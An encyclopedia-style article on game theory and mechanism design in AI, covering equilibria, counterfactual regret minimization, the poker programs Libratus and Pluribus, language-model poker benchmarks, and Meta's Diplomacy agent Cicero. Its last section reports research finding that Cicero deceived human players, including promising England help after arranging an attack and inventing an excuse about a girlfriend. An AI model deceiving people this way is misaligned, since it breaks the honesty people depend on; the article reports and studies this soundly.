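# Game theory and mechanism design in artificial intelligence

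## Describing an interaction as a game, and how this entered AI

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Mechanism design is the inverse problem of finding rules under which self-interested players will produce a desired outcome. Both developed mainly in economics, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted them late, once they began to build programs that share an environment with other programs or people that have different aims.

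In a game, the consequences of an agent's choice depend on the choices of other agents, who are themselves trying to work out what the first one will do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is not a game, because it requires beliefs about the weather but not about another agent's reasoning. To describe a situation as a game, a modeller writes down the players, their possible actions, what each player knows when acting, and each player's payoff for every outcome. A payoff is a number for how much the player values the outcome, all things considered, so it should reflect spite and a sense of fairness as well as money.

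A strategy is a complete rule for acting in the game. When each player moves only once, a pure strategy specifies a single action, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the others do, but many games have none. A more general concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

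In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess and two-person poker are examples. Poker also has imperfect information, meaning that a player must act without seeing part of the state of the game, in this case the opponent's cards. Simultaneous moves have a similar effect, because neither player can see the other's choice before making their own (Lazebnik and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2019, *Game Theory*, lecture slides for an AI course in Illinois).

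### Two-finger Morra

The field's standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), illustrates these ideas with a small game, two-finger Morra. Two players, Even and Odd, each show one or two fingers at the same time. Even wins 2 if both show one finger and 4 if both show two, and loses 3 otherwise. Odd's payoffs are the negatives of Even's.

| Payoff to Even | Odd shows one | Odd shows two |
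|---|---|---|
| **Even shows one** | 2 | −3 |
| **Even shows two** | −3 | 4 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable here. If both players show one finger, Odd would switch to two to win 3. Even would then switch to two to win 4, Odd would go back to one, and Even would follow, returning them to where they started. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed.

The derivation in Stanford CS221's *Games*, slides for another AI course, begins with Even showing one finger with probability p. Against an Odd who shows one finger, Even expects 2p − 3(1 − p), which is 5p − 3. Against an Odd who shows two, Even expects −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p. An Odd who knew p would pick whichever is lower. So Even wants the p at which the lower of the two is as high as possible, and since one line rises with p and the other falls, that is where they cross:

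5p − 3 = 4 − 7p, so 12p = 7 and p = 7/12.

Both expressions then equal −1/12, so Even loses an average of a twelfth of a unit per round, whatever Odd does. This is a little surprising, since the four numbers in the table add up to zero, which makes the game look fair. It also matters that p is exactly 7/12. If Even flips a fair coin instead, Odd can show one finger every time and win an average of half a unit per round, six times as much.

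Herndon and Lan (2019), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, do the same calculation for Odd and find that Odd should also show one finger with probability 7/12, which limits Even's expected payoff to −1/12. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and −1/12 is the value of the game to Even.

The two calculations agree because the order in which the players commit doesn't matter when they can use mixed strategies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes this for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. With pure strategies the order does matter, since Even loses 3 when announcing a number of fingers first and wins 2 when Odd announces first. With mixed strategies, Even can announce the probability 7/12 in advance without doing any worse, as long as the draw in each round stays secret. The theorem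 follows from the duality of linear programming, the branch of optimization that deals with linear objectives under linear constraints. Linear programming also gives a practical way to compute the strategies.

### When an equilibrium is worth having

In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) treat as the central result about two-person zero-sum games that each side can secure the value of the game even if the opponent knows its strategy. This makes equilibrium a safe goal for someone building a program to play such a game, because the program's expected result won't fall below that value, even without a model of its opponent.

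An equilibrium strategy limits a player's expected losses, but it isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Suppose Odd is a beginner who always shows two fingers. Even could win 4 every round by doing the same, but an Even who sticks to p = 7/12 still loses an average of 1/12 per round, because at that p both of Odd's choices have the same expected payoff. In games where mistakes do reduce the opponent's payoff against it, an equilibrium strategy profits from them, though usually less than a strategy that targets them.

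Outside zero-sum games even the safety goes. *Thinking about mechanism design* (2026), a blog post, uses two firms that can each cooperate or defect:

| Payoffs (Firm 1, Firm 2) | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm 2 cooperates, Firm 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Firm 2 defects, Firm 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore dominant for Firm 1, and the same reasoning holds for Firm 2. In the only equilibrium, both firms defect and get 1 each, although neither has made a mistake and both would have got 3 by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately and who each do better by testifying against the other.

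A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all are better off if all cooperate. It can have many players. Lazebnik and Hasegawa-Johnson give the example of fifty states deciding whether to control their emissions. Controlling emissions costs a state 10 and polluting costs it 5, but each polluter also costs every other state 1. Polluting is the dominant strategy, but if all fifty states pollute, each bears a cost of 5 + 49 = 54, compared with 10 if they all control their emissions.

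Other games have too many equilibria. In chicken, two drivers head for each other. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 to the one who goes straight; if neither swerves, both lose 10. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go straight and the other to swerve. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and crash. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and all equilibria have the same value.

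Even when a game has only one equilibrium, predicting that the players will play it requires many assumptions, which Lazebnik and Hasegawa-Johnson list. Every player must be rational, be able to compute the equilibrium, and carry out their strategy without mistakes. The payoff matrix must be accurate. Each player must believe that changing their own strategy will not lead the others to change theirs. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

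Accurate payoffs are perhaps the hardest of these to obtain. Steven LaValle, in *Concerns Regarding Game Theory*, counts the need to know other players' costs among the theory's most basic limitations, since even a single decision maker's costs are hard to determine. In the ultimatum game, for example, Alice proposes how to split a sum of money, and if Bob refuses, neither gets anything. If Bob cared only about money, he should accept any offer above zero, but people tend to refuse offers they find unfair. Bob may well get something out of punishing Alice, in which case he is rational and the modeller wrote down the wrong payoffs.

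An equilibrium can also be hard to compute, and if players can't find it, it isn't obvious why we should expect them to play it. Linear programming efficiently solves two-player zero-sum games whose payoff matrix is written out. For general games, Halpern's mid-2000s survey, *Computer Science and Game Theory*, reports that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means computer scientists believe no algorithm can do it in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

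In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who wants only a guaranteed minimum expected payoff can drop most of the listed assumptions. Even can guarantee at least −1/12 by having its own payoffs right, calculating its strategy correctly and randomizing properly. The guarantee holds however Odd plays, so Odd need not be rational, careful or able to do the calculation.

### From distributed AI to the textbooks

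For a long time, AI researchers mostly studied agents acting alone, such as programs for planning or medical diagnosis. Chess and checkers programs did have an opponent, but they could deal with it by searching through possible moves.

Distributed AI, which took shape around 1980, put several agents to work on one problem. In *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, Michael Wooldridge divides this work into three stages: the agents break the problem up, solve the parts, and combine the answers. Reid Smith's contract net (1980) is a procedure for assigning the parts. A program with a task to delegate announces it to the others, and those able to do it reply with bids describing how well suited they are. The first program awards the contract to the best bidder, which may then subcontract pieces in the same way. The procedure resembles a market, except that bidders have no reason to lie because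 all the programs serve the same goal. In *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) call this setting distributed problem solving and note that the question of individual preferences does not arise in it.

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth raised that question in "Deals among rational agents" (1985). They gave the agents different goals, described their encounters with payoff matrices like the ones above, and showed that agents able to make binding promises can reach outcomes that other agents cannot. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each can promise to cooperate if the other does. In the book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin applied mechanism design to software agents. In their approach, the designers of different machines agree beforehand on rules for the machines' negotiations, and look for rules under which a machine gains nothing by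 misreporting its tasks.

In the same year Michael Littman brought games into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The standard model had one agent moving through a series of states. Littman's Markov games have two or more agents, whose actions together determine the rewards and the next state. Game theorists had studied these games since the 1950s as stochastic games. Littman's learning algorithm for the two-player zero-sum case treats each state as a small matrix game. It solves these games by linear programming while it learns the entries of their matrices.

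From the late 1990s, the internet gave the subject practical urgency. Shoham and Leyton-Brown open their textbook with a program that shops online for its owner and must take into account the programs of rival buyers and sellers. Shoham (2008) describes an "application pull": engineers had to analyse and design systems that span many parties, each with its own information and interests, and game theory was by far the most developed theory of such interactions. Economists and computer scientists began attending each other's conferences, and Halpern found a remarkable increase in joint work in the decade before he wrote.

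Successive editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, show how far game theory and mechanism design entered mainstream AI. The first edition (1995) had no section on either subject. The second (2003) added sections on both, according to its preface, after the material on how a single agent should decide under uncertainty. The third (2010) kept them there, giving them about 18 pages at the end of a chapter on complex decisions. For the fourth, Russell and Norvig brought in Wooldridge and wrote a whole chapter on multiagent decision making, which is chapter 18 in the US edition and 17 in the global one and runs to about 46 pages before the summary. Its longest part covers non-cooperative games, in which players cannot make binding agreements, and includes the assistance game, where a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows.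 The chapter then covers cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and divide what they earn, and ends with collective decisions, including votes, auctions and Smith's contract net.

Russell and Norvig use game theory for agent design, which looks for the best strategy in a given game, and for mechanism design, which looks for a game whose solution, for given players, is the wanted outcome. AI courses have adopted this division. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent designer working for Firm 1 will have it defect. A mechanism designer can fine each firm 3 for defecting, which lowers the payoffs for defection from 5 to 2 and from 1 to −2 and makes cooperation dominant. In the example of the fifty states, Lazebnik and Hasegawa-Johnson tax each polluter 49, the harm it does to the others, so that polluting costs 54 and cleaning up costs 10. Shoham thought it natural that mechanism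 design in particular should appeal to computer scientists, who spend much of their time designing protocols.

Shoham was more sceptical about game theory's use in agent design. Almost none of the programs in the Trading Agent Competition, a contest between automated traders, used the game's Nash equilibrium, and the same was true of chess and checkers programs. Their builders put most of their effort into search, planning and good rules of thumb, and a small but important part into reasoning about the opponent. Shoham suspected that the theory idealizes too much by assuming players who reason without limit about each other's reasoning, and suggested starting with players of modest ability and adding sophistication only where a situation calls for it. Limits on the players' abilities can also change which strategies are in equilibrium. When two players know in advance how many rounds of the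 prisoner's dilemma they will play, the theory predicts that they defect in every round, but cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players are machines with too few internal states to count the rounds.

Shoham did not dismiss equilibrium. He listed as exceptions two of the trading programs, which used a rough equilibrium estimated from data, and a top-scoring poker program, which computed equilibria of a simplified version of its game. Chess and checkers were also weaker evidence against using equilibrium than they look. Both players see the whole board, so a program that searches deeply enough approaches equilibrium play, whether or not its builders think of it that way. In poker, where cards are hidden, a program that computed approximate equilibria had beaten top professionals within ten years.

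## Computing a strategy under hidden information: Libratus and Pluribus

That program was Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. It beat four professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and in 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at tables of six. Both programs play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards over four betting rounds. A player can fold, giving up the hand, call by matching the highest bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. Two players must put in money before the betting starts, and the larger of these forced bets is the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand (mbb/game).

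### Why chess-style search fails

A chess program can search forward from the current position and ignore every position the game didn't reach. This doesn't work in poker, partly because the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold, and the hand will earn very little. Occasional bluffs give them a reason to call, but a player who bluffs constantly loses money when they do. A program therefore needs a probability for each action with every hand it could be holding, including the ones it doesn't have.

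It also can't solve one part of the game in isolation. Brown and Sandholm show this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret. Suppose player 1 searches one move ahead, as a chess program would, and assumes equilibrium play from there on. In equilibrium, player 2 picks each option with probability 1/3, and against that rock, paper and scissors all have an expected payoff of zero. The search rates the three options equally, so player 1 could settle on always playing rock. Player 2 can then switch to paper and win every time. The estimate of zero was correct only if player 1 played all three options equally often, which is the strategy the search was supposed to find.

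If a game is small enough, the safe approach is to solve the whole game at once. Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10^13 decision points, and researchers nearly solved it exactly in 2015. The no-limit version has 10^161. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that a computer cannot go through a game that size even once.

### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimization

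The method behind all of these programs builds on regret matching, a simple rule for learning from past play. Suppose a player chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper. Rock lost 1, paper would have tied, and scissors would have won 1. The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the player actually earned, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. Regret matching sets the probability of each action in the next round in proportion to its regret, which gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

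If the opponent then plays rock, the new mixed strategy has an expected payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1, so this round's regrets are 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3. Adding them to the earlier regrets gives totals of 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, and the next strategy is 1/12, 7/12 and 1/3. An action with a negative total gets probability zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

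Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, extends the rule to games with many moves. It keeps separate regrets for every information set, meaning a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. In poker, an information set consists of the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The program plays both sides against each other and repeats four steps, which Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, set out as follows:

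1. Work forward from the start of the game and compute the probability of reaching each point under the current strategies.
2. Work backward from the final payoffs and compute v(I, a), the value of action a at information set I, and v(I), the average of those values under the current strategy.
3. Add v(I, a) − v(I) to the running total of regret for that action, R(I, a).
4. Make the next probability of each action proportional to R(I, a) where this is positive, and add the current strategy to a running average.

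The word "counterfactual" refers to how step 2 calculates the values. It weights them by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to a situation, but assumes the player was trying to get there. Otherwise the program would learn almost nothing about situations that its current strategy avoids.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that after many rounds neither player's average regret exceeds some small number ε. Then player 1's best reply to player 2's average strategy would earn at most ε more than player 1 earned on average, and the same holds for player 2. One player's earnings are the other's losses, so their average earnings cancel, and the two best replies together earn at most 2ε. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching from the average strategy. The bound on the error shrinks in inverse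 proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

This result applies to the average strategy, while the latest strategy may keep cycling, as it did for Even and Odd in Morra. The result also holds only for two-player zero-sum games. A weaker guarantee holds in every finite game. Average regret still goes to zero, so in the long run each player does as well as the best single strategy would have done against the same play by the others.

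For large games, Brown and Sandholm use Monte Carlo CFR, a sampling version of the algorithm. In each simulated hand, one player tries every available action while the program draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random. Libratus also mostly skipped actions whose regret was very negative, which made the computation about three times faster.

### Libratus

Libratus begins with a simplified game that allows only a selection of bet sizes, since a $101 bet is hardly different from a $100 bet. In the last two betting rounds it also groups similar hands, reducing 2.4 billion card combinations in the final round to 1.25 million groups. Monte Carlo CFR then computes a strategy for this smaller game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. The blueprint is detailed for the first two rounds, and Libratus usually follows it directly there. It is crude for the last two, where Libratus uses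 it only to estimate how much each hand is worth.

When play reaches the third round, Libratus solves the rest of the hand again in finer detail. Earlier programs did this by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm call that unsafe, because an opponent who has played differently will hold a different mix of hands and can take advantage. Their safe method gives the opponent a choice, for each possible hand, between playing on and taking a fixed payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. The solver then looks for a strategy for Libratus that makes playing on no better than taking the payoff, whatever hand the opponent holds. If the opponent makes a bet that the blueprint doesn't include, Libratus adds the bet and solves again, whereas older programs rounded it to the nearest size they included.

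The safe method limits exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a worst-case opponent than an exact solution of the game would. The benchmark is the least exploitable strategy that can be reached by changing only the re-solved parts. If the estimates of what the opponent's hands are worth against the benchmark are never off by more than some amount, the resulting strategy is more exploitable than the benchmark by at most twice that amount. Larger errors weaken this bound, and nobody knows how large they are in the full game. When a hand first reached the third round, Libratus instead used unsafe solving, which often does well in practice and needs less computation in advance.

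The last part of the program ran overnight. Human opponents looked for bet sizes that the blueprint handled badly. Each night Libratus picked about three first-round sizes that they had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, and computed proper responses to them. It used the opponents' bets to find weak points in its own strategy, and the repairs work against anyone. It did not try to exploit the opponents' habits, because that would have made it exploitable in turn.

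To find out how much re-solving contributes, Brown and Sandholm used three versions of poker small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly:

| Exploitability (mbb/game) | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No re-solving** | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| **Unsafe re-solving** | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| **Safe re-solving** | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in one game, but in another it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as it had been. Safe solving cut exploitability by more than a factor of four every time. In a further test, the opponent could make a bet missing from the simplified game. The program that rounded such bets had an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/game, compared with 119 for safe re-solving.

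The full game is too large for this kind of measurement, so the evidence there comes from matches. Against Baby Tartanian8, the champion program of 2016, the raw blueprint scored −8 ± 15 mbb/game (a 95% interval), which is no better than even. With re-solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28. Brown and Sandholm also removed the blueprint's rarest actions in the late rounds, which raised its score to 18 ± 21 even though it makes a strategy more predictable and so more exploitable.

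In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who split a $200,000 prize pool according to their results. It won by 147 mbb/game overall and finished ahead of each player. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at around 50 mbb/game. Treating the hands as independent gives a P value of 0.0002. They weren't quite independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but that seems unlikely to matter with a margin this large.

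DeepStack, which Matej Moravčík and colleagues developed at the same time, re-solved from the first betting round onward. This was feasible because it searched only a limited distance ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of what followed. To avoid the rock-paper-scissors problem, the network took as input the probabilities of all the hands each player might hold. Training it required solving huge numbers of partial games beforehand. DeepStack also beat professionals, though they were not specialists in the two-player game, and Brown and Sandholm note that nobody had shown it beating the earlier top programs.

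### Six players

The theory that justified Libratus no longer applies with six players. Finding an equilibrium is already hard in two-player games whose payoffs don't sum to zero. Adding a third player who makes no decisions, and whose payoff offsets the other two players' total, turns any such game into a zero-sum game that is just as hard. Even approximate equilibria are hard to compute in general, and with more than two players the best complete algorithms can handle only a handful of strategies per player.

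Even having an equilibrium might not help much. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players simultaneously choose spots on a ring, each trying to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but the arrangement can be rotated by any amount, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and takes their place in it, the players will almost certainly not be evenly spaced. The same problem arises in chicken but not in two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for Pluribus to consistently beat strong humans rather than to play an equilibrium.

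They kept the method, however. Six copies of the program played one another using Monte Carlo CFR to produce a blueprint, which Pluribus follows for most of the first betting round before switching to search. Solving to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, takes too much computation with several opponents, so the search usually has to stop early when many players are still in. At the stopping point, each remaining player picks one of four ways to play the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans toward folding, calling or raising. In rock-paper-scissors, this would let the opponent inside the search switch to paper, so "always rock" would no longer score as well as an even mix.

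Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, not only its actual hand. It estimates its opponents' hands by assuming that they have bet as its own strategy would have. Brown and Sandholm (2019) acknowledge in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that this is unsafe search, with no guarantee even for two players. They reduce the risk by always solving from the start of the current betting round, which allows for the possibility that opponents have played differently within that round.

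Pluribus needed surprisingly little computation. Its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus had used around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). During play, Pluribus ran on 28 cores and took about 20 seconds per hand. Brown and Sandholm attribute this efficiency mainly to the early stopping, which they estimate reduced the computation and memory needed by at least five orders of magnitude.

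Two experiments tested Pluribus. In one, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five humans at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million playing poker. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which could not deliberately collude.

| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | One-tailed P |
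|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five humans, one Pluribus** | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| **One human, five copies** | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

Ten thousand hands would normally be far too few, so Brown and Sandholm removed some of the luck with a technique called AIVAT, which uses the known probabilities of the cards and of Pluribus's own actions. After each of these random draws, AIVAT subtracts the estimated value of the outcome and adds the average estimate over all possible outcomes, so a lucky card counts for less. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour either side. They cut the variance by a factor of about nine, which makes 10,000 hands about as informative as 90,000 without the correction.

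### How much a match can prove

The Pluribus result is much less secure than the Libratus one. With five humans at the table, the win rate was 1.9 standard errors above zero. That is significant on the one-tailed test that Brown and Sandholm used, but a two-tailed test would give a P value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The humans also played 13 more hands than planned, and including those hands would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9. In the other experiment, when each human's results were taken separately, Pluribus was significantly ahead of Elias but not of Ferguson. Pluribus came out ahead in both experiments, however, and together they are good evidence that it was the stronger player.

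A match measures the average result against particular opponents over a particular period. It doesn't measure exploitability, since the worst-case opponent may not have played. Brown and Sandholm observe that Pluribus won steadily throughout the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals had found no weakness to exploit. But they also mention programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 that beat top players and then began to lose as people gained experience against them. Pluribus has a fixed strategy and no guarantee, so the same could in principle happen to it.

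### Solvers and language models in 2025 and 2026

Solvers have since become faster and need far less computing power. Li and Huang's *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) runs CFR on a single desktop machine at about 20 rounds per second, on a two-player game tree with more than a billion nodes. The tree stops before the end of the game, and the solver uses a neural network beyond that point. Their *GPU-CFR* rearranges the same calculation to suit graphics processors and runs 30 to 80 times faster than the best earlier GPU version. The update rule is still the one from the four steps above.

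GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software, has a solver that beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues, who work there, reported how general-purpose language models did against the solver over 5,000 hands each. Every model lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/game, while GPT-4 lost 1,362, about twice as much as a program that folds whenever it can't check. Some errors were elementary. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit.

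The models are probably weaker than these losses suggest, because the GTO Wizard solver plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adjust to exploit a predictable player. Provost and colleagues found that the models mix their actions too little and seem to base their play only on their own hand, so an opponent who did adjust could presumably win much more.

Expert advice helps language models considerably. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models a library of rules written by experienced players, along with a program that selects the rules relevant to each decision and limits the model to reasonable actions. GPT-5.5's losses to the same solver fell from 132 ± 25 to 57 ± 21 mbb/game. That is a smaller loss than Slumbot's, and the model used no solver during play, although the experts had themselves learned from solvers. The figures date from May 2026, and newer models may well do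 better. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker programs that competed in six-player tournaments, and Claude 4 Sonnet came first.

Comparisons between language models need many hands. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) had each model play only 100 hands against Slumbot. GPT-5 mini had the highest average return, 2,355 mbb/game, sixteen times Libratus's margin over the professionals, and a small Qwen model finished ahead of GPT-5. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play one another for 900,000 hands in total, with each set of cards dealt twice and the seats swapped so that both sides got the same luck. GPT-5 mini came last in that study, losing 949 mbb/game.

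## Negotiating and cooperating with others: Cicero and cooperative AI

Pluribus learned six-player poker by playing against copies of itself, although no theorem guaranteed success. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest that self-play may have worked because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate. Their program, Cicero, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which it is hard to make progress without cooperating with other players.

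Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and whoever controls more than half of them wins. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Then everyone writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit needs support from a second unit to dislodge another, and the supporting unit may belong to a different player. Much of the talk is about getting this support, but promises aren't binding. Two players can both gain at the expense of a third, so an alliance benefits both until one of them does better by breaking it.

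### Why self-play is not enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play can find a strategy that is safe against any opponent. When players need to cooperate, it may instead find a convention that works only among copies of the same program. For example, a program that learns to drive on roads where every other car runs the same program might settle on keeping left. That is a good equilibrium there, but it would lead to crashes in France, where people drive on the right. More training wouldn't help, because nothing in the game indicates which side people use.

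Bakhtin and colleagues mention earlier negotiation programs that did well at their task after self-play but had begun using language nobody could interpret. Even in games where players couldn't talk, a self-play algorithm that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly with several people because it didn't follow the norms that potential allies expected.

A program that only imitates records of human games would know the norms, but it would also copy people's mistakes. Cicero combines imitation with planning, using an algorithm called piKL. The imitation part is a model that predicts, from the board and the conversation, how likely a person would be to make each move. Call that probability τ(a) for a move a, and let Q(a) be the move's expected value given what the other players are likely to do. piKL gives each move a probability proportional to

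τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where λ determines how closely the result follows human habits. Suppose people would choose move A with probability 0.8 and move B with probability 0.2, but A is worth only 0.3 and B is worth 0.5. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × e^0.3 ≈ 1.08 and 0.2 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.33. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23, hardly different from the human ones. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 × e^3 ≈ 16.1 and 0.2 × e^5 ≈ 29.7, and the probabilities become about 0.35 and 0.65.

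The value of a move depends on what the others do, so piKL has to repeat the calculation. In each round it values every player's moves against the others' average strategies so far, applies the rule, and adds the result to the averages. These converge to an equilibrium of a modified game, in which each player's payoff is the expected value of their strategy minus λ times its distance from human play. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which explains the last two letters of the name.)

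A program that stays close to human play can still make surprising moves. Meta used a version of piKL in Diplodocus, a program for the version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early, which players often treat as an act of war, and still finished in an extremely strong position.

### From conversation to orders

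Cicero updates its plans every time it sends or receives a message. The whole process has five steps:

1. Predict what each of the other players will do, by running piKL on Cicero and that player with their conversation as the starting point. Conversations are private, so the prediction assumes that the player doesn't know what Cicero has agreed with anyone else.
2. Find the best reply to those predictions. Here λ is only 0.003, so human habits count for little unless two moves are almost equally good.
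3. Choose an intent for the message, consisting of Cicero's planned move and a move for the recipient. Among the moves the recipient might plausibly make, Cicero picks the one that is best for itself.
4. Write candidate messages that fit the intent, using a language model with 2.7 billion parameters.
5. Discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent, or would make the planned move less valuable, for example by giving it away to its victim.

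In one test position, Cicero played France and offered to end a fight with England. In the first version, England accepted, and Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew its own fleet. In the second, England replied that it couldn't trust France, and Cicero estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and attacked first. In the third, England agreed on condition that France also move two armies away from the coast. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies where they were.

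The language model learned from 40,408 human games containing 12.9 million messages. To teach it to follow intents, Bakhtin and colleagues labeled each message with the moves it implied. To get these labels, they trained another model on conversations that seemed truthful and used it to predict what the two players would do if the conversation ended with that message. The moves that players went on to make would have been unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. Experts judged 93% of the resulting program's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

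Cicero then played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 different people, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents and 14.3% for an equal split among seven players. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The website tells its users in general terms that it has taken part in AI research, but nobody told these players that they were facing a program until the research was over. One player mentioned suspecting it in a chat after a game.

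### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI presents honesty as one of the agent's strengths. This claim rests mainly on the fact that Cicero writes its messages from the move it actually plans to make.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined Cicero's game records and called it "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England help against any invasion there, and once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs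 in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so their case doesn't depend on whether Cicero has beliefs or intentions.

Cicero's design allows much of this deception. It plans only the current turn. Its intent for later turns comes from a model of what people would do, so a promise about next year isn't based on a plan. Cicero can also change its move after describing it to someone, without having to tell them, and the last filter removes many of the messages that would have warned a victim. Chat about a girlfriend involves no moves, so the intent doesn't cover it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) concludes that the deception was neither intended nor expected, and came from pursuing goals through dialogue in a game that punishes players for revealing hostile plans. The North Sea case is harder to excuse as a change of plan, because Cicero had arranged the attack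 before it made the promise.

A few selected conversations can't show how often Cicero did this. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it in 24 new games. Each game had two to four people, who knew that a program was playing, and Cicero filled the other seats. Software compared what players wrote with the orders they gave. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to one another. However, only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the software looked for specific moves, so it missed promises of a general alliance.

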